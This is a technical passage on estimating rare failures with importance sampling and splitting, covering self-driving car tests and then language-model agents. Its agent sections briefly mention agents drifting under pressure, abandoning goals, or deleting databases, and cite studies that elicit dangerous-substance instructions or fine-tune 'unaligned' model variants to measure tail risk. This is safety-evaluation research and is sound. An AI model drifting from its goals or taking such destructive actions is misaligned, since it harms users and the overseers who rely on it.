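For a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs 100 × (M/P² − 1) draws, where M is the average of w(x)² × I(x) under q. Here M is (20/1.95) × exp(−39) and P² is exp(−40), so M/P² is 27.9 and the tester needs about 2,700 draws. Plain sampling would need 18 million times as many.

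The choice of q matters a great deal:

| Mean of the test distribution | Draws that exceed 20 | Draws needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real distribution) | 2 in a billion | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 0.005% | 2.9 million |
| 20 | 37% | 2,700 |
| 200 | 90% | 11,000 |

With a mean of 200, nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate is less precise than with a mean of 20 because most draws are so extreme that they have almost no weight. The estimate then depends on the few that fall just above 20, so a test that produces more failures is not always better.

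The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every draw would then have a weight of P, so one draw would be enough to find P. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing P, but testers can try to get close to it.

### Cut-ins on Michigan roads

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied importance sampling to a single manoeuvre, in which a human driver changes lanes in front of a faster automated car.

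Zhao and colleagues first needed to know how people change lanes. They used recordings of ordinary driving from a field study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 cars carried equipment that measured the distance to other vehicles. They found 403,581 lane changes in the recordings and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing.

Next they fitted p. They described each lane change by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They took the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision so that the dangerous cases lay in the upper tail. A Pareto distribution fitted the reciprocal of the gap, and they used an exponential distribution whose mean depended on speed for the reciprocal of the time to collision.

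They searched for q using the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of lane changes from a trial q and picked out those that ended in a crash. They set the new mean of each reciprocal to its average over those crashes, weighted by the likelihood ratio, then repeated the process with the new q. Each round should bring q closer to the ideal distribution, which contains only crashes.

The best q depended on the event under study. The search mainly changed the time to collision for crashes and the gap for "conflicts", in which the automated car merely comes too close to the other vehicle.

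The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, the latter based on a 2011 Volvo. Zhao and colleagues stopped each test when the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate:

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Miles simulated with importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
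| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These ratios overstate the effect of importance sampling because the baseline includes all the driving between lane changes. A lane change with a closing gap happened only about once every 7.6 miles. For conflicts, plain sampling needed 5,900 simulated lane changes and importance sampling needed 364, a reduction by a factor of about 16. The remaining factor of about 170 came from skipping the miles between lane changes, much as a simulated clock skips an agent's idle time. Importance sampling probably contributed more for crashes because they are rarer. If each simulated lane change covered about a tenth of a mile, importance sampling would account for a factor of about 150 for crashes.

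The conflict rate from importance sampling matched the rate from plain simulation. Both simulations used the same fitted distributions, so the match confirms that the reweighting worked but does not test whether the distributions were right.

### From single manoeuvres to whole drives

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested complete driving systems, including one that steered from camera images, in a photo-realistic simulator. Each drive covered about 2 kilometres of a Californian highway with five other vehicles, which were controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The distribution p covered the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 of the network weights, so the other drivers behaved slightly differently in each simulation.

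In simulations by O'Kelly and colleagues, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. These ratios are far below those for lane changes, partly because they compared numbers of simulations, which leaves out the gain from skipping miles. They also had about 500 quantities to vary, and had to keep q close to p to keep the likelihood ratios stable.

The instability arises because the weight of a drive is a product over all its steps:

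w(x) = Π p(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here uₖ is what the other vehicles do at step k, and sₖ is the state of the traffic at that step. Suppose the ratios at different steps are independent and each squared ratio averages 1.1. After 100 steps, the average squared weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, so a handful of drives will dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by changing the traffic as little as possible. All the other vehicles normally follow p. When a crash is possible, a formula picks the most dangerous nearby vehicle and a manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out. At all other steps p and q are the same, so the ratio is 1 and adds nothing to the variation in the weights.

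Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to make the crash estimate as precise as possible. Crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data would have been useless, so they kept only the critical moments. In 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the steps.

A simulated car crashed in about one in 6 million of these drives in ordinary traffic and about one in 300 in the altered traffic. Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed for the same precision fell only by a factor of about 2,100, from 190 million to 91,000, because the crashes had unequal weights. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane highway, the number of tests needed fell from 1.7 million to 1,800.

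Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, among virtual vehicles whose positions they sent to it by radio. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. They had simplified the traffic model for these experiments because the realistic one would have required around 10,000 laps. The results show that the method works with a physical car, but the crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

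More recent work from the same university tries to make the simulated traffic more realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drivers who sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers adjusted the rates of such errors until the crashes resembled those in real records. Part II (2026) reports that the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. This match is partly a result of the adjustment, so it is weak evidence that the simulated drivers would respond realistically to an automated car.

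In this traffic, the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A crash rate that high hardly requires importance sampling, because plain simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 30%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 10 million miles.

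The test also helped find faults. When another vehicle entered a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware.Universe got stuck while planning a new path. Liu and colleagues reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

Some researchers use these techniques only to find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a commercial self-driving truck and found failures in a cut-in scenario where plain sampling had found none. Used this way, the techniques are a qualitative test, because a crash rate can't be calculated from a list of failures without weights.

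### Failures that the test distribution misses

The greatest danger in importance sampling is an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. This happens when q concentrates on one kind of failure and rarely produces another.

Suppose X measures how sharply the traffic ahead slows down, with negative values when it speeds up, and has a standard normal distribution in real traffic. The car crashes when X is above 4, which happens in about 3 drives per 100,000. Because of a fault nobody suspects, it also crashes when X is below −3, which happens in about 135 drives per 100,000. The tester expects hard braking to cause crashes, so they draw X from a normal distribution centred on 4.

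After 10,000 tests, the estimate will be about 3 crashes per 100,000 drives, with an apparent standard error of 2%, but the true rate is about 44 times as high.

The estimator is still unbiased, because the test distribution is above zero everywhere. About one draw in 800 billion will fall below −3, with a weight of nearly 500 million or more. Such draws would bring the average up to the true value, but no real test will contain one. The condition that q must cover every failure is therefore too weak in practice. Testers need a q that produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the test.

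*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the usual checks can miss this kind of error, and demonstrates it on a problem with two separate failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, while reporting an error below 5% in most cases. Estimates from a different technique, which approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, were 30% to 40% too low.

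The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may contain a milder case. For the camera-based system, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than plain sampling at all four danger thresholds they report. At one threshold, it gave 19 dangerous events per 100,000 drives, with a standard error of 3, while plain sampling gave 43, with a standard error of 9. This could be chance, because the four comparisons are not independent, but a missed failure region would produce the same pattern.

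A network that learns q can also learn to miss failures. When Feng and colleagues trained theirs on data from its current q, it underestimated the crash rate. If that q stopped producing some manoeuvre, the training data no longer included the crashes the manoeuvre caused. The reward also encouraged this by penalizing crashes with large weights, since the network could avoid the penalty by not producing those crashes. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data from a fixed distribution in which the vehicle followed ordinary traffic behaviour 99% of the time.

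Testers can protect the final estimate in a similar way by drawing some of the cases from real traffic. If 10% of the cases come from p, no weight can exceed 10. In the example of the hidden fault, 1,000 of the 10,000 tests would then be ordinary drives, and there would be about a 74% chance that the fault caused at least one crash among them. One such crash would raise the estimate about thirtyfold and widen its error, which would alert the tester. This would not help with a fault that causes one crash in a million drives, because 1,000 ordinary drives would almost certainly miss it.

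The way testers choose dangerous manoeuvres can also lead them to miss unfamiliar failures. Liu and colleagues rank manoeuvres by how likely each is to make a human-like driver crash. Their test therefore does not make situations that any human would handle easily more common, even though an automated car may crash in them.

### Bounds with a guarantee

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the crash probability instead of the probability itself. They assume that if a case causes a crash, so does every case that is at least as extreme in every respect. Under this assumption, a car that avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared for three seconds will also avoid one when that vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared for two seconds.

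Each test without a crash therefore proves that a whole block of milder cases is safe. Arief and colleagues treat everything outside these blocks as a possible crash, so this region must contain every real crash. They then use a neural network to draw a simpler boundary around the region without cutting any of it off. Finally, they find the most likely case in each part of the region and sample around all of them, so that q does not miss any part. The result is an estimate of an upper bound, which can be too high but has only a small, controlled chance of being much too low.

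Arief and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds while the leading car changes its acceleration every four seconds. Plain sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds of computing with their method, compared with 3.7 months with plain sampling.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about danger that real systems can violate. The roundabout fault in Autoware.Universe appeared only at particular relative positions, like the valves that failed at one temperature but worked at higher and lower ones. A test on either side of such a fault could lead the method to wrongly mark it as safe. The method also assumes that the inputs follow normal distributions, although Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to some other distributions.

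### When the traffic model is wrong

Even a perfect q cannot correct a mistake in p, since every weight is calculated from p. O'Kelly and colleagues say the estimated probability is meaningful only insofar as testers can estimate p from data. Their recordings also predate the cars they want to test, so the recordings contain no information about how people drive around automated vehicles.

The tail of p, where the crashes are, is the hardest part to estimate. Zhao and colleagues found that Pareto and exponential distributions fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential because it was simpler. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, so extreme cases are more likely under it.

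The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. A Pareto distribution with mean 1 and a shape parameter of 0.01 is so close to the exponential that 10,000 observations could not reliably distinguish them, but its chance of exceeding 20 is five times as high. If the wrong distribution were fitted, more simulated tests would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Even a million real observations from the exponential distribution would seldom include a value above 16, so the probability of exceeding 20 comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

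If testers later find a better p, they can recalculate the weights without repeating any tests, because the outcome of each case stays the same. This works well if the old tests included enough of the cases that the new p makes more likely.

The simulator can be wrong in other ways. In the Autoware.Universe tests, Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of the surrounding vehicles, so the estimated crash rate leaves out any crash caused by failing to detect something. They also say that simulating human driving realistically over long periods is still hard. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect what happens on real roads.

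### Likelihood ratios and acceleration factors

An acceleration factor and a likelihood ratio both convert test results into estimates for normal use, but they correct for different changes:

| | Accelerated life test | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | How severe the conditions are | How often each case occurs |
| Correction | One acceleration factor for all units at the same stress | A separate likelihood ratio for each test case |
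| Where the correction comes from | A law for the failure mechanism | The probabilities p and q |
| Effect on testing time | Each unit fails sooner | Fewer runs are needed |

Testers can use importance sampling without knowing why a car crashes. They only have to know how common each case is on real roads, and the car's response determines whether the case ends in a crash. Feng and colleagues used the same altered traffic on a second simulated car without retraining the network, and again needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic.

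Importance sampling also excludes failures under conditions that never occur in use. If a motor never runs above 130 °C, p is zero for a test at 150 °C, so any failure at that temperature has a weight of zero. This protects the estimate from artifacts of extreme stress, like the new failure mode in the electromagnet insulation. But it also means importance sampling can't replace an accelerated life test, which gets nearly all its information from conditions outside normal use.

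But importance sampling requires a much fuller description of normal use than the motor insulation test did, where engineers could summarize normal use as a single temperature, 130 °C. Zhao and colleagues used recordings from 1.3 million miles of driving to describe a single driving manoeuvre, and they still had to guess the shape of the distribution's tail.

Importance sampling also leaves the length of each run unchanged. In the tests of 25-kilometre drives, the simulated car still had to cover all 25 kilometres each time. The method saves time when failures are rare because they depend on an unusual combination of events, but not when they are slow to develop. The Patriot battery's clock error grew at the same rate in every run, so choosing different test cases would not have revealed its effects sooner.

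## Using importance sampling on language-model agents

Importance sampling is in one respect easier for language-model agents than for vehicles, because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes, while vehicle testers have to estimate how likely human drivers are to do something. An evaluator can alter the model so that it fails more often, then use those probabilities to correct the result exactly. But nobody outside the AI companies knows what mix of tasks agents receive, and the corrections become unstable over long runs.

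### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. One agent drove a simulated car and the other kept a simulated humanoid on its feet. Each episode began with a randomly chosen track shape for the car or starting posture for the humanoid.

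The fully trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so its own record contained too few falls to identify the dangerous postures. Uesato and colleagues instead fitted a neural network to records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. The network predicts f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x.

To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent on the one with the highest f. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from the ordinary distribution, kept each with probability √f(x), and reweighted the results. They used the square root because the same starting condition can lead to failure on one run and not on another. With the square root, they kept a condition with a 1% chance of failure a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth as often.

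| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% confidence. The predictor typically cut the testing needed to find a failure by factors of 198 and 3,100, but cut the testing needed to estimate the rate by only 14 and 34. An estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search only has to find one failure of any kind.

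A developer of language-model agents could train such a predictor on the records of older models. Uesato and colleagues warn that the method stops working if weaker agents fail in different ways from stronger ones. That is a risk here because GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure that newer models resisted, and a predictor trained on its failures might pick out the wrong tasks. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

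### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied very small models with one, two or four layers. Each model read a random string of tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and output the next token to which it gave the highest probability. The output therefore varied only because the input was random. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular token, and chose tokens for which that probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

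They gave each method 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. For reference, they ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. (Even then, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, so the rarest reference values are rough.)

Wu and Hilton compared two versions of importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for inputs. One version of importance sampling measured which input tokens raised the target's score and drew those tokens more often. The other changed one input token at a time and favoured inputs that gave the target a high score. The better version of activation extrapolation split the model's final internal state into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined parts from different samples into billions of artificial ones.

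Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, say that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, so the estimate falls to zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the codes as random.

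These experiments studied behaviours consisting of one token, which is far from what agents do. Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the world.

### Forecasts from the worst queries in a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what a developer can learn from a test in which nothing goes wrong. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model's output shows an unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

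They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries n. They defined a score ψ = −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, and a and b are constants. The line implies that −log p for the worst query in n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold increases in n shrink it to about 3.4, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻³·⁴, or 0.04%.

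Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that a Claude model wrote to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

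This method resembles an accelerated life test more than importance sampling, because it extends a fitted line beyond the data. The line has better support than most such lines, because extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect its form and Jones and colleagues could check it by running the larger test. However, they checked it over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

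Agents would require much more computation. In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specified output, which requires no sampling. When they counted any answer that contained a key ingredient, they drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. For an agent, each output would be a complete run. The forecast is also for a larger number of queries, so it doesn't cover what happens when each run gets longer.

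### Sampling from an altered model

An evaluator can also keep the query fixed and make the model itself more likely to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and reweight them to reflect the original model's probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

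Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights, training it to make the event more likely while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. Their main events were simple enough to check, such as whether a particular word or word fragment appears in a continuation of "Once upon a time". For 50-token continuations and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Including the time spent training the altered model, their method used about 1/950 as much computing time.

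The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, importance sampling cut computing time by at most a factor of 11, and plain sampling took less time for the more common events of this kind. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

The same correction works for an agent that uses tools. The probability of a run is

p(run) = p(task) × Π p(aₖ | hₖ) × p(rₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

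where aₖ is everything the model writes at step k, including its reasoning, rₖ is the result the tool returns, hₖ is the history up to that point, and the product runs over all the steps. If the evaluator alters only the model, the task and the tools behave as before, so their probabilities cancel. The likelihood ratio is then

w(run) = Π p(aₖ | hₖ) / q(aₖ | hₖ)

where q is the altered model's probability. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how likely each tool result was. But they need both models' probabilities for every token, which usually only the company that owns the model can provide.

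### Likelihood ratios over a long run

The steps' likelihood ratios multiply, as they do for a drive. If the ratios are independent and each step's squared ratio averages 1.05 under the altered model, which is a mild change, the squared ratio for a 1,000-step run averages 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²¹. A test of practical size will almost certainly include none of the rare runs that dominate this average, so its estimate is useless.

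A step also contains many tokens. If the model writes 200 tokens per step, an average of 1.05 per step allows only about 1.00024 per token, so the altered model has to be almost identical to the original at nearly every token.

A large spread in the ratios across all runs is harmless if the failing runs have similar ratios. Yang and colleagues divide the error into two parts, one from failures that are still scarce under the altered model and one from unequal ratios among the failing runs. Suppose a tenth of the altered model's runs fail. If all the failing runs have the same ratio, 900 runs are enough for a relative standard error of 10%. If their average squared ratio is 100 times the square of their average ratio, the evaluator needs about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

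The penalty in their training is meant to keep the ratios similar. It worked over the lengths they tested, which needed about 350 samples for 10 tokens, 260 for 30 and 1,100 for 50. But many single agent steps are longer than 50 tokens, and no experiment shows that the ratios would stay similar over a whole run.

Another remedy is to alter the model at only a few steps, as Feng and colleagues did with traffic. With 20 altered steps out of 1,000, the average squared ratio is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. This suits failures that occur at an identifiable decision, such as whether to delete a database, but not gradual drift, where the evaluator cannot tell in advance which steps matter.

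*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the same product of ratios to runs of the Go2 robot, which failed about once in 2,800 ordinary runs. Plain sampling would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

### The unknown mix of tasks

Task probabilities cancel only if the evaluator draws tasks from real use. Vehicle testers had recordings of ordinary driving, but there is no comparable public record of what people ask agents to do, what files they supply and how the tools respond.

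An agent's overall failure rate depends as much on how often it encounters a difficult kind of task as on how often it fails at that kind. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks in which two documents contradict each other, and never otherwise. If one task in 1,000 has such documents, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If one in 100 does, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. Running the agent on more of these tasks gives a more precise estimate of the 1%, but the overall rate remains unknown without an estimate of how common they are in deployment.

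A company with records of its users' requests does not need a formula for the distribution of tasks, because the method of Uesato and colleagues requires only a large supply of ordinary cases and a predictor that takes little compute. Suppose the predictor marks 1% of recorded tasks as risky, and the company makes 1,000 runs on marked tasks and 1,000 on unmarked ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a marked task and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for an unmarked one. If 50 runs on marked tasks fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/2,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, plain sampling would produce about one failure in 2,000 runs.

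A single failure on an unmarked task would triple that estimate, because its ratio is 99 times that of a marked task. It would also suggest that the predictor misses some kind of task.

Old records may also not reflect how a model will be used later. Jones and colleagues note that users may use models in new ways as capabilities change, and that attackers adapt to the model. Replaying a recorded task requires tools that behave as they did for the user. If the test tools never time out, the estimate omits failures that begin with a timeout.

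### Splitting: copying the runs that get closest to failure

Splitting also makes failures more common, but it doesn't change the model. The evaluator defines warning levels that a run passes on its way to failure. When a run reaches a level, the evaluator saves its state and continues several copies from there.

Suppose there are three warning levels, and a run at any stage has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. The chance of failure is then 1 in 10,000. The evaluator starts 1,000 runs and makes ten copies of each run that reaches a new level. On average, this gives:

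| Stage | Runs started or continued | Runs that reach the next stage | Value of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to level 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Level 1 to level 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1/10 |
| Level 2 to level 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 1/100 |
| Level 3 to failure | 1,000 | 100 | 1/1,000 |

Each of the 100 failures counts as a thousandth of a run, so the estimate is 100 × (1/1,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 19% of the estimate. Splitting used 1,000 starts and 3,000 continuations, while plain sampling would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same precision.

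This example is favourable because every run at a given level has the same chance of failing. In practice the copies share a history, and if most of the 100 failures come from copies of two or three original runs, the evaluator has much less evidence than 100 independent failures would provide.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of splitting to text. The method periodically groups partly written answers that look similar, copies answers in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones. It adjusts each answer's weight to keep the estimate unbiased, even when the grouping is poor.

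The grouping still determines how precise the estimate is. In one test, a small model wrote stories, and about 1 in 80,000 was toxic enough to count. The best grouping used the model's internal state early in the story and a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, probably because the opening words of a story are little help in predicting how it will end. Random grouping needed over five times as many.

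Even the best result was only about a twofold saving, although about 77% of the final stories were toxic, some 60,000 times the ordinary rate. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the spread between repeated estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated, probably because many of the toxic stories had grown from the same few openings.

One advantage of splitting over altering the model is that the same runs still give an unbiased estimate if an evaluator later widens the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, estimates from the versions of splitting that used the model's internal state stayed within about 3% of the reference value. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold.

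To use splitting on an agent, an evaluator needs a score that rises before the failure. The gauges from the section on degradation, such as recall accuracy, have not been shown to predict abandoned goals. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead predicts from a partial run whether a web agent will fail. It uses only what an observer can see, so it could supply a score for agents whose internal state the evaluator cannot access.

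Some failures may give little early warning. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely agents followed the usual sequence of tool calls in successful and failed runs of the same tasks. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, and differed only slightly at 75%. An evaluator who used this measure to choose which runs to copy would be choosing almost at random during the first half of the run.

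The evaluator also needs saved states from which runs can restart, and these must include the agent's environment. Ten copies cannot share one live email account without interfering with each other. The runs must also involve some randomness after they restart. If the model always chose its most likely token and the tools always gave the same replies, all ten copies would do the same thing.

### Rare failures and slow failures

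Like importance sampling, splitting reduces the number of runs an evaluator needs to see a rare failure, but it does not shorten a run in which the failure takes a long time to develop.

Suppose an agent adds a wrong entry to its notes once every 100 steps on average, independently of what came before, and fails when the notes contain 50 wrong entries. About half of all runs will fail within 5,000 steps. An evaluator who can run the agent for only 500 steps at a time alters the model so that it adds wrong entries ten times as often, and about half of the short runs then fail.

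Importance sampling will correctly convert this result into the probability that the original model makes 50 mistakes within 500 steps, which is about 2 × 10⁻³². This figure is not useful for predicting the outcome of a 5,000-step run, in which failure is as likely as not.

An accelerated test would work in this invented case. With ten times as many mistakes, the agent fails ten times sooner, so the evaluator could multiply the failure times by ten without using likelihood ratios. This scaling is valid because, as with the leaking bookstore server, the example specifies what builds up and at what level the agent fails.

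The best method therefore depends on whether a failure is rare, slow or both:

| | Can happen early in a run | Needs a long build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A few short runs | A few full-length runs |
| Rare | Importance sampling or splitting on short runs | Splitting on full-length runs |

Splitting saves some work even on full-length runs, because the copies do not repeat the steps before the saved state. It does not shorten the evaluator's wait. If a failure develops only on the eleventh day of a task like the Fermat project, somebody has to run the agent through all eleven days at least once to observe it.
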